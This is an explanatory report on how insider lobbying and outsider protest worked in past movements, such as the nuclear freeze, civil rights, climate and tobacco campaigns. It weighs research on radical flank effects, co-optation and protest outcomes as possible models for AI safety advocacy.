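# Insider and outsider tactics in past movements as models for AI safety

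## Insider and outsider tactics, and why AI safety advocates study past movements

AI safety advocates try to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will cause severe harm, including human extinction. Some advise governments and AI companies or take jobs there, while others march, stage walkouts or go on hunger strike. Earlier campaigns on nuclear weapons, nuclear power, AIDS drugs, tobacco, climate and farm animals all combined work inside institutions with pressure from outside, and AI safety advocates now cite them as models. Whether the models fit depends on what this combination achieved and whether the conditions behind it exist for AI.

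Insider tactics, such as lobbying, expert advice, negotiation and work inside an institution, seek change through people who already hold power. For example, safety advocates working within regulatory bodies argued for transparency rules and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Both went into the European Union's AI Act of 2024, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

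Outsider tactics seek change by pressuring people in power through protest, civil disobedience, boycotts, referendums, hostile lawsuits or mass membership. In the summer of 1995, the oil company Shell announced that it would dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a worldwide boycott, which it could do without access to Shell's management. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reports that drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, especially in Germany, that sales dropped within days, and that the company gave up the plan.

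Insider and outsider tactics form a spectrum, from a private briefing for a minister to the occupation of a building site, with public testimony, petitions and permitted marches in between. Lawsuits are hard to place because a suit that helps a regulator enforce its own rule is close to insider work, while a damages claim against a company is hostile.

Organisations move along this range too. *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2023) examines climate policymaking in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden, where groups face markedly different levels of competition for access to decision-makers. In all four countries, the type of organisation did not dictate its tactics. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace both lobbied and demonstrated, and fossil fuel companies both lobbied and ran media campaigns. An organisation's associates were a better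 guide to its tactics, since groups usually used the same tactics as their collaborators and learned from others who shared their policy views. It is therefore safer to apply the labels to tactics than to organisations. Individuals also change roles. *Elites, Policy, and Social Movements* (Pettinicchio, 2017) describes activists inside institutions who become movement leaders or even protesters, and people who move in the opposite direction.

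Neither approach is inherently more effective, at least in EU lawmaking. De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) analysed media coverage and more than 200 interviews with people who had worked on 78 policy proposals for *Lobbying strategies and success*. Appeals to the public succeeded when the lobbyist's position had popular endorsement in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition. The study concerns interest groups in Brussels, so it is weaker evidence about blockades than about press campaigns. Using both approaches also costs money, and Antoine argues in *Lobbying global venues* that groups invest in both when the policy is complex and they have more resources.

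### Why the question is live

AI safety work began mostly as expert advice and lobbying. Advocates took research jobs at the leading AI companies and posts in government and at think tanks. Transformer credits this approach with transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and with the British AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies to test their models. Some of the gains did not last. Insider work depends on who is in office, and President Trump rescinded the order after he succeeded Biden. The EU made plans to weaken and delay the AI Act. In August 2025, a network of political funding committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry.

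By late 2026 the movement also included marches, walkouts and hunger strikes. On 20 October activists in 50 US cities and college campuses joined a walkout to "freeze AI", though KQED counted only about two dozen at OpenAI's San Francisco office (*‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the climate group Sunrise Movement and a nurses' union. On 19 November, when the AI company Anthropic began trading on the stock market, AI researchers and local people protested at its headquarters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*), and police arrested some of them (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Two days later about 1,000 people attended a rally by PauseAI, a group that wants a moratorium on advanced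 AI, and on 5 December hundreds marched through London with Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Callender used this outsider tactic partly to demand an insider one, lobbying. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) lists among Callender's demands that Anthropic stop work on AI that improves itself and that it put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty.

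### Two measures of success

Advocates who ask whether a past movement "worked" may have different things in mind. The sociologist William Gamson separated two of them in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, quotes Gamson's definitions. Acceptance means that a group's antagonists treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. New advantages are gains for the people on whose behalf the group acts, during the campaign or in its aftermath. In plainer words, a movement can become a legitimate voice, and it can win the policy. Gamson combined the two measures into four outcomes:

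| | Wins new advantages | Wins no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted as a legitimate voice** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption | Collapse |

Preemption also has an unrelated legal meaning, which matters in the history of tobacco. In law, a higher level of government preempts lower levels when it bars them from making stricter rules.

Officials may accept a movement for years before they change any policy. They can easily grant a meeting or a seat on an advisory panel, but a new rule usually takes money or freedom of action from somebody who will resist it.

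A movement can also win policy without being accepted, because officials may simply want the trouble to stop. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied poor people's movements, argued that governments make concessions to end disorder and withdraw them once the disorder fades. If that is right, a movement without a lasting place in politics may be unable to defend what it has won. *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (Giugni 2008) reviews many attempts to test the argument, most of them on the American urban riots of the 1960s, and finds no clear-cut answer.

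A movement can win part of the policy it seeks. The Townsend Plan, an American organisation of the 1930s, demanded a pension of $200 a month for the elderly and quickly gained almost a million members. Congress never enacted the plan, which looks like failure by Gamson's standard. Yet Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, report that legislators endorsed by the organisation significantly increased spending on old-age programmes. Amenta and colleagues prefer to judge a movement by the collective benefits it produced, meaning gains that reach a whole group whether or not its members took part.

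Amenta and colleagues also divide lawmaking into four stages: putting an issue on the agenda, settling the content of a bill, passing it, and carrying it out. Protest has the most influence at the agenda stage. The later stages require skills that an organization built for mass recruitment may lack. The Townsend Plan had many members but could not present coherent testimony in Congress, and opponents used its $200 demand to reduce public support for the more modest bill it was sponsoring. This is one practical reason to combine insider and outsider tactics, but combining them is difficult because a demand that attracts members can make lobbying harder.

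### Counterfactual impact

A law that passes after a march might have passed anyway. A campaign's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Historians can observe only what happened, so they have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

It is not certain that even the Brent Spar boycott changed Shell's mind. Shell's sales fell during the boycott and it then retreated, but Giugni points out that a third party, such as a senior politician, could have caused the change. The effect of the East German protests of 1989 is harder to judge. A commemorative march in Leipzig in January drew between 150 and 200 protesters; from 16 October the Monday marches drew between 110,000 and 450,000, and the Communist government fell. But Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and the cracks in the alliance of Communist states had already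 weakened the regime, and arguably the marches could not have grown so large without them. A protest will seem more powerful than it was if the same change both helps it grow and weakens its target.

Benefits sometimes reach people who hardly campaigned for them, so a group's gains alone don't show that its campaign worked. Amenta and colleagues cite John Skrentny's research on the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules, which gave certain minorities better access to jobs. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from the rules although the organisations representing them had made little effort to obtain the benefits. White ethnic groups sought the same benefits but failed because of how policy makers perceived them.

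Findings about a protest's influence can also depend on how researchers measure it. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* compares two studies of the civil rights movement's effect on American laws against job discrimination. Paul Burstein counted the sponsors of each bill and found no influence from protest. Wayne Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since protest might lead legislators to write stronger bills without bringing in more sponsors.

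Another problem with using past movements as models is that researchers write at length about strong and successful movements but seldom study failures in depth. Kolb notes that comparisons of anti-nuclear movements often include France, Germany and the United States, where mobilisation was strong, and much less often Belgium, Canada or Japan, where it was weak. Without the weak cases, researchers can't tell whether a movement's strength affected the outcome. Advocates who take lessons from famous campaigns inherit the same bias, and they would benefit from looking for forgotten campaigns that used the same tactics and achieved nothing.

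A campaign can also leave things worse than they would have been without it. Some campaigns have provoked repression and heavier policing. A confrontational group can also either lower or raise support for moderate groups in the same cause, which scholars call the radical flank effect.

### Co-optation

Insider tactics also carry the risk of co-optation, in which a movement is given access or symbolic concessions that weaken its demands. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson describe how people in power use apparently cooperative practices to absorb challengers without giving them new advantages. The challengers can then no longer appear credible and independent, so they lose legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. Such a movement may be worse off than one that never gained access, because it has lost its reputation without gaining anything.

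The corresponding worry in AI is called "safetywashing". Critics fear that companies will use safety advocates' work as cover while continuing to build more powerful models at full speed. Advocates inside the companies can answer that they have won computing power for research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), which Transformer counts among their successes.

Access alone doesn't show whether a group has influence or has been co-opted. Two groups may sit on the same panel, and one may get a rule changed while the other only gets its name on the final report. Telling influence from co-optation requires asking whether the decision would have been different if the group had stayed away, and what the group gave up to attend. These are again counterfactual questions, and they are harder to answer for a private negotiation than for a public vote. People in power also don't always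 want to absorb their critics, and Holdo and Bengtsson write about elites who prefer not to.

### The campaigns in outline

The table below groups participants by their role in each campaign. The last column lists what happened afterward, whether or not the campaign caused it.

| Campaign | Years | Inside | Outside | Target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons freeze | 1980–1987 | Members of Congress, arms-control experts | Local freeze groups, marchers | US and Soviet governments | Non-binding House resolution in 1983; no freeze |
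| US nuclear power | 1970s–1980s | Lawyers and scientists at licensing hearings | Site occupiers | Utilities and nuclear regulators | Long delays; one of two planned reactors opened at Seabrook, New Hampshire |
| AIDS drugs | 1987–early 1990s | ACT UP's treatment specialists | ACT UP's demonstrators | US drug regulator and health research agency | Faster access to drugs; patient seats on research committees |
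| Smoking bans and lawsuits | 1970s–1998 | Health officials, medical charities | Nonsmokers' groups, states that sued | City councils and tobacco companies | Local smoking bans; 1998 settlement with 46 states |
| National tobacco deal | 1997–1998 | Health negotiators, state attorneys general | Health advocates opposed to legal protection for companies | Tobacco companies and Congress | Bill failed in the Senate |
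| US carbon limits | 2007–2010 | Environmental groups allied with companies | Grassroots climate groups | Congress | Bill passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate |
| Mass climate protest | 2018–2022 | Legislators, policy advisers | Extinction Rebellion, school strikers, Sunrise Movement | British and US governments | British net-zero law in 2019; US climate spending law in 2022 |
| Farm animals | 2000s–2020s | Negotiators with food companies | Protesters, ballot campaigners | Food companies and state voters | Cage-free pledges; California ballot law in 2018 |

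## How confrontational protest changes support for moderate groups

Two rival theories describe what happens to moderate groups when a more confrontational group takes up the same cause. In the first, which psychologists call contrast, moderates gain support because they look reasonable beside the radicals. In the second, called assimilation, people stop telling the groups apart, so the whole cause looks extreme and the moderates lose support along with the radicals.

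The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the phrase "radical flank effect", defines radicalism in his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* by how legitimate a group's goals, rhetoric and tactics seem to outside audiences. The same group can therefore count as radical in one decade and moderate in another.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines's 1984 study examined donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to the magazine Waging Nonviolence (2022). During those years the movement became more militant, and the late 1960s brought Black Power and urban riots. White donors nonetheless gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP, according to a summary of Haines's work by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. The radicals in that summary include Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference,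 which few people would call radical today.

The donations fit the contrast theory, but they don't prove it. Sit-ins and riots made civil rights a leading national issue, and that alone could have brought in money. Causation could also run the other way, because radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics when a moderate rival is winning the public's attention.

In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Chenoweth and Schock criticise Haines for treating funding and support as if they were political success. They also object that most research on positive flank effects looks at a single movement, often an American one. Gamson's study of American protest groups across many causes found that the presence of more militant organisations did not make less militant ones more likely to succeed.

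Some single-movement studies suggest how a moderate group might benefit. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on the Texas women's movement, where moderates publicly distanced themselves from radicals and used this to appeal to politicians. The contrast between moderates and radicals may therefore depend partly on what the moderates do.

### Experiments with invented protest groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. The researchers decided at random who read about radicals, which removes the doubt about cause and effect.

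In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating and using animals. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Every participant then read the same description of a second, moderate group that held demonstrations. The other experiment applied this design to climate change. Its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars, while the moderate group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

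Both experiments supported the contrast theory. When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in the climate one. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's tactics reduced its own support by about four times as much as the moderate group gained. Participants who had read about radical tactics also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, as the theory predicts.

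Radical goals made much less difference than radical tactics. In the climate experiment, some participants read about a group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and others read about one that wanted a 15-year phase-out for cars and heating. The goal had no significant effect on any measure of the moderate group's standing. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust actions more than mission statements. Outside the laboratory, people may not even know a group's goal. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes a survey of 250 people about Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and disrupted sports events to stop new oil and gas licences. Although 83% had heard of the group, only 17 of the 250 could state its demand reasonably accurately.

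Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may lead participants to contrast the two groups, because they read about one right after the other. In ordinary life, weeks may pass between a news report about a blockade and a leaflet from a moderate charity, and by then people may remember only a general dislike of activists. The experiments also did not include an opponent who insisted that the two groups were the same.

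Later experiments have given mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave participants fictional newspaper articles about two protest groups. The articles described both groups as peaceful, both as violent, or the larger one as peaceful and the smaller one as violent. In the first study, 485 people in Britain read about a dispute over sustainable catering at a university. Average support for the peaceful larger group was 3.36 out of 7 when the smaller group was also peaceful, and 4.12 when the smaller group was violent. This increase of half a standard deviation is much bigger than the one Simpson and colleagues found.

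The second study, with 455 Americans and a campaign against fracking, did not replicate that result. The moderates' overall gain was small and not statistically significant, though participants who already sympathised with environmentalism did support them more. The clearer effect was on the violent group, which participants judged more harshly beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

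Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the moderate group. The study had a good chance of detecting a gain as large as the original one, so it casts some doubt on the original result. But it was far too small to rule out the more modest gain that Simpson and colleagues found in their experiments.

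A preregistered French experiment is a more serious challenge because it had 8,001 participants, almost three times as many as Simpson and colleagues had. The researchers described a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports no evidence that the extreme actions increased support for a more moderate climate group. Together, the experiments suggest that a moderate group might benefit slightly from a radical one but shouldn't count on it.

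### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022 Social Change Lab was able to look for the effect during a real campaign because it knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would spend a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the campaign began, and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group in the survey was Friends of the Earth, an established environmental charity. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden later published the results in *Nature Sustainability* (2024).

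Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% of the public. This rise alone is weak evidence that the blockade had an effect, because the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and put climate change in the news. Social Change Lab therefore compared individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more between the surveys tended to show larger increases in support for Friends of the Earth and in identification with it. Both associations were statistically significant.

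The summit might still explain the result. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit, and the summit might have warmed them to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab answers that the summit should then have raised support for climate policies among the same people. Support for those policies did rise overall, but not more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, and the association was if anything slightly negative. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, since news coverage might change people's feelings about a charity and a policy by different amounts. The survey also named the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

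There were also hints of polarisation. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies more if they identified with Friends of the Earth, and less if they did not. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall awareness, but not when they compared changes over the two weeks, so it may reflect differences that existed before the blockade. Berglund and colleagues conclude that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent".

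German evidence suggests that the effect can be brief and depend on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups, the moderate Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. Short bursts of coverage of Last Generation's protests were associated with more support for Fridays for Future in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but with less support in comments at right-leaning outlets. Neither pattern held over longer periods.

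Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of research on flank effects found that radical groups can either raise or lower support for moderate ones. According to the summary in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, many studies report gains for moderates, while losses are more likely when the radicals use violence. Moderates can benefit even if the radicals are unpopular, but the public must find the radicals' concerns understandable and must not see their actions as morally unacceptable. The review also treats cases with no change as exceptions. That may be partly because journals have long preferred positive results to null ones.

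### Support for the cause itself

A moderate group might gain members from another group's blockade and still lose the policy they both want. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which Willer and Feinberg wrote with Kovacheff before they studied flanks, describes three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support because people identified less with the movement. In the published version, *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), people who reacted badly to the protesters also became less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their politics. The dilemma is that extreme tactics can pressure institutions and win publicity, but they also drive away the public.

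The French experiment also found that extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger drops.

Several other studies found that people disliked the protesters without turning against the cause. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint hurt the group responsible but not the wider climate movement. Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues (2026) tested reactions in Germany in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*. Blockades and attacks on art lowered sympathy for the movement, whereas peaceful demonstrations raised it. The drop was largest among left-leaning participants,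 the people a climate group would normally recruit, while right-leaning participants had little sympathy to lose. Neither change in sympathy carried over into support for climate policy.

*Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (Mannoni, 2026) measured how climate protests that target artworks affect donations as well as opinions. About 1,000 Italians took part in the experiment and could donate a cash bonus to an environmental organisation. Most disapproved of the protests, but reading about them had no meaningful effect on participants' donations, environmental concern or voting intentions.

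The political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt found a backlash that these broad questions could miss. Participants read news reports about a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), they were then 10 to 19% more likely than a control group to name climate change as a major issue, but slightly less favourable to the activists' demands. People who read about the Danish protest against new motorways became more likely to want new motorways. General concern about climate change stayed the same. Vandeweerdt considers the gain in attention significantly larger than the backlash.

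A later British trial used a far wider range of protests. Vandeweerdt and a collaborator collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection. They then compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, they report preliminary results:

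| Measure | Level without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top national problem | 13% | Up 13% |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47% | Up 3% |
| Sees themselves as an environmentalist | 54% | Down 5% |

Policy support rose in this trial, unlike in the earlier study. One possible reason is that the questions were about general policies, such as phasing out new petrol cars, which readers may not have connected with the protesters' demands. The trial also avoids a weakness of many earlier experiments, which used invented groups and sometimes tactics much more violent than those British activists usually use. But nobody knows whether the effect of one article fades within a week or builds up over hundreds of articles.

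It is also unclear how to weigh a gain in policy support against a drop in the number of people who identify as environmentalists. When the researchers asked twelve colleagues which mattered more, six leaned towards policy support, one chose identification and five thought the question too uncertain to answer. The drop in identification could matter more to an organisation that depends on volunteers than to one that lobbies ministers.

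### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

The evidence for the contrast theory is weaker for violence against people than for blocked roads. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to topple a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Of the 48 campaigns that had an armed group fighting alongside them or elsewhere in the country, 22 (46%) succeeded, compared with 35 of the 58 (60%) without one. With so few cases, a gap of this size could be due to chance. The success rate was lowest, at 41%, when the armed group came from within the movement.

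Armed groups may also harm nonviolent campaigns indirectly, by reducing participation. After adjusting for the country's population, campaigns with an armed group beside them drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others. Larger campaigns were more likely to win. Violence may keep people at home by making every form of protest more dangerous. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that activists could also take up arms because a peaceful campaign has failed to attract a crowd. They conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite armed groups, and that armed groups are seldom the reason for their success.

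Most of these campaigns faced governments that used force against them, so we can learn little from the figures about the effects of a roadblock in a democracy. But the figures are evidence against the idea that more extreme radicals always make moderates more successful.

### Rain and votes

People's survey answers minutes after reading an article may not predict how they vote. Election results are a better test, but protests are usually largest where the cause is already popular, so simply comparing places with and without protests would be misleading. Some researchers address this with a natural experiment, which uses a chance event, in this case rain on the day of the protest, to separate causation from correlation.

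Madestam and colleagues (2013) used this method to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Rain keeps some people away from a rally.
2. Whether it rains in a particular county on a particular day has nothing to do with the county's politics. Some places are always wetter than others, so the researchers look at whether the day was unusually wet for that place and date.
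3. If rainy and dry counties were otherwise alike, a difference in their later votes should come from the difference in their rallies.
4. Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the effect of each protester.

Rain on the day of the rallies cut the later Republican vote by 1.04 percentage points as a share of the population and 1.55 points as a share of votes cast. Rain did not raise the Democratic vote as a share of the population, which suggests that the rallies brought out Republican supporters rather than converting opponents. Each additional protester was associated with about 12.6 additional Republican votes, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 21.

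The method fails if rainy and dry counties differed in some other way, so the researchers ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Rain on the day of the 2009 rallies should not predict how people voted in 2008, and it didn't. The researchers also repeated the calculation with rainfall on 627 other dates, and almost none produced as large an effect as the day of the rallies. This second test matters because neighbouring counties tend to get rain together, so the study's 2,758 counties are not 2,758 independent pieces of evidence. A calculation that ignored this would make chance patterns look significant.

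A similar study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests shows why these tests are necessary. Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) estimated that the protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 2.7 points. But in six of their nine placebo periods, rain also appeared to have a statistically significant effect on the vote. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, before the protests began, appeared to have almost as large an effect as rain during them. The researchers suggest that a wet spring often continues into a wet June, so the earlier rain may appear to matter only because it predicts rain during the protests. That is possible, but the same results would appear if voting patterns in wet and dry counties were already diverging. The study is therefore not good evidence that the protests changed the vote.

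Two more studies reached conclusions similar to the Tea Party study's. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that counties with unusual rain on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, were less supportive of environmental protection in later surveys and, a decade later, had more birth defects, which pollution can cause. Rain on other days had no such effect. Larreboure and González (2021) linked the 2017 Women's March to a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the vote share of female candidates. Rain did not predict attendance at that march, however, so they used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather conditions that did, which makes errors harder to spot.

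The average effect across the Tea Party, Earth Day and Women's March studies is about 1.6 points, though the Earth Day study measured opinion instead of votes. If three similar studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the average of all six would be about 0.8 points and barely distinguishable from chance. All three events were large, peaceful, nationwide and held in the United States, so they are good evidence about mass marches but not about a dozen people blocking a motorway.

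Violent protest had the opposite effect in the one rainfall study that examined it. Wasow (2020) estimated that violent protests in the 1960s lowered support for the Democrats among white voters by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly five points either way. Wasow also found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, but that comparison is weaker evidence because it did not use rainfall. Chenoweth and Schock describe an earlier version of the research, in which more Americans named "law and order" as the country's top priority when there was more violent protest, and more named civil rights when there was more nonviolent protest.

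Haines found that donations to moderate civil rights groups rose during the same period as these riots. Both findings can be true because donors and voters are different people. A riot could persuade a sympathetic foundation to give the NAACP more money and a white suburban voter to choose a Republican. An organisation that judged the riots only by the donations it received would have missed the effect on voters.

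### What officials and companies do

Nearly all of this research measures opinions, donations or votes, but much confrontational protest has a different purpose. Mannoni cites research in which climate activists describe governments, not the public, as their main target, and a blockade can cost a company money whatever bystanders think of it. A survey of the public would not detect how a government responds to the disruption. A minister might open talks with a moderate group to end it, even if the group is no more popular than before, or might equally respond with tougher policing that affects moderates and radicals alike.

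Public opinion still matters to officials. Berglund and colleagues cite long-run studies of the American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements, in which protest rarely changed policy unless the public was favourable and the movement had political allies. The Tea Party study is one of the few to link protest to what politicians did as well as how people voted. Members of Congress from places where it was dry on the day of the rallies later voted slightly more conservatively.

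## One simple demand backed by marches and referendums: the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s followed an earlier campaign that had helped win a treaty. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons above ground, which spread radioactive fallout. American scientists had lobbied politicians and lectured the public about the bomb since the 1940s, many of them through the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and fear of fallout gave them a larger audience. In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer describes how two groups divided the work. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) kept to conventional politics, while the Committee for Non-Violent Action specialised in direct action.

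The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stopped nuclear testing in 1958, and President Eisenhower joined him five months later. This pause helped lead to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. The treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make an underground explosion look 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavern, which von Hippel and colleagues call an exaggeration. The Soviet government distrusted American demands for inspections.

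The treaty dealt with the fallout that had frightened the public, but it did not restrain the arms race. Meyer points out that the number of nuclear tests rose after 1963.

### Asking both sides to stop

Randall Forsberg began as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a test ban had broken down because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. *Calling to Halt* (Martin, 2011) quotes her reaction: "Why not compromise on five?" She later studied arms control and founded her own research institute.

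In December 1979 Forsberg spoke to Mobilization for Survival, a coalition of anti-nuclear groups. Its main backers wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed a bilateral freeze, in which both countries would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, and each could check that the other had stopped.

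Meyer argues that governments had turned back earlier peace movements by replacing the fear of nuclear war with the fear of a nuclear-armed enemy. Forsberg's plan addressed that second fear by being bilateral, so the United States would give up nothing unless the Soviet Union did the same. The freeze also had to cover all production, testing and deployment. Any new missile would then be proof of cheating, and according to *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, an article in *Scientific American*, a complete halt would be easier to verify by satellite and on-site inspection than a partial one.

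Forsberg wanted insiders' support from the start. Early endorsers included William Colby, a former CIA director, and George Kennan, an architect of American Cold War policy. She and the activist George Sommaripa also drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then the wider public, before entering electoral politics.

At the first national conference, in March 1981, some activists hoped to use the freeze to challenge American militarism in general, including interventions in poorer countries. The participants decided to concentrate on the freeze, because broader criticism might drive away people who had never joined a protest. The organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast, and Forsberg said she wanted the movement to be "very middle class".

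### Ballots, a march and the bishops

Activists led by Randall Kehler first put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won by about three to two and carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up, won the presidency on the same day. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities in the area that Reagan carried. This was an early sign of the campaign's broad appeal, but also of a weakness, because people could support the freeze and still vote for a candidate who opposed it.

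Reagan's presidency then helped the campaign grow. Members of the new administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war, and by March 1982 more than half of Americans in one poll saw Reagan as a nuclear risk-taker. That month, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest political rally in American history. The organisers had timed the march for a United Nations session on disarmament, and the campaign delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the UN.

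That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona. It also won in 34 of the 37 cities and counties that voted on it. More than 18 million people voted, 60% of them in favour, according to David Cortright, a scholar and disarmament advocate writing for the Kroc Institute. The votes did not bind the federal government.

California's freeze referendum passed by 52% to 48%, the narrowest of the statewide wins that Maar and Martin describe, and the campaign made compromises to win it. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman, paid for consultants and direct mail. He had the organisers add a promise that the United States would verify Soviet compliance and remove a proposal to spend the savings on social programmes, which polls suggested might lose almost 10% of the vote. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements. One activist complained that it had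 failed to build local networks that could produce a hundred letters at short notice or send twenty people to sit in at a congressman's office. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, who opposed the freeze, to the Senate.

Support was also conditional. One *New York Times*/CBS poll found 72% in favour of a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed for a freeze that would lock in a Soviet advantage. Some of the movement's leaders thought its support was "a mile wide and an inch deep".

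The Catholic bishops were a different kind of ally because they had moral authority over voters Reagan needed. In November 1982, 276 of them met to debate a draft letter that condemned the arms race and rejected talk of "winnable" nuclear wars, and they endorsed a freeze. Reagan had won Catholics by only one percentage point in 1980, so his staff stayed polite in public and claimed the letter agreed with their policy. Maar also found an unsigned memo from that December that proposed dividing the bishops and their followers by drawing attention to Reagan's opposition to abortion, which the bishops shared.

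### A freeze resolution and money for missiles

Representative Edward Markey and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield took up the demand in Congress in early 1982. In June the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze by 26 to 9, with seven Republicans in favour (The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected a freeze and backed Reagan's proposal to cut warheads by a third.

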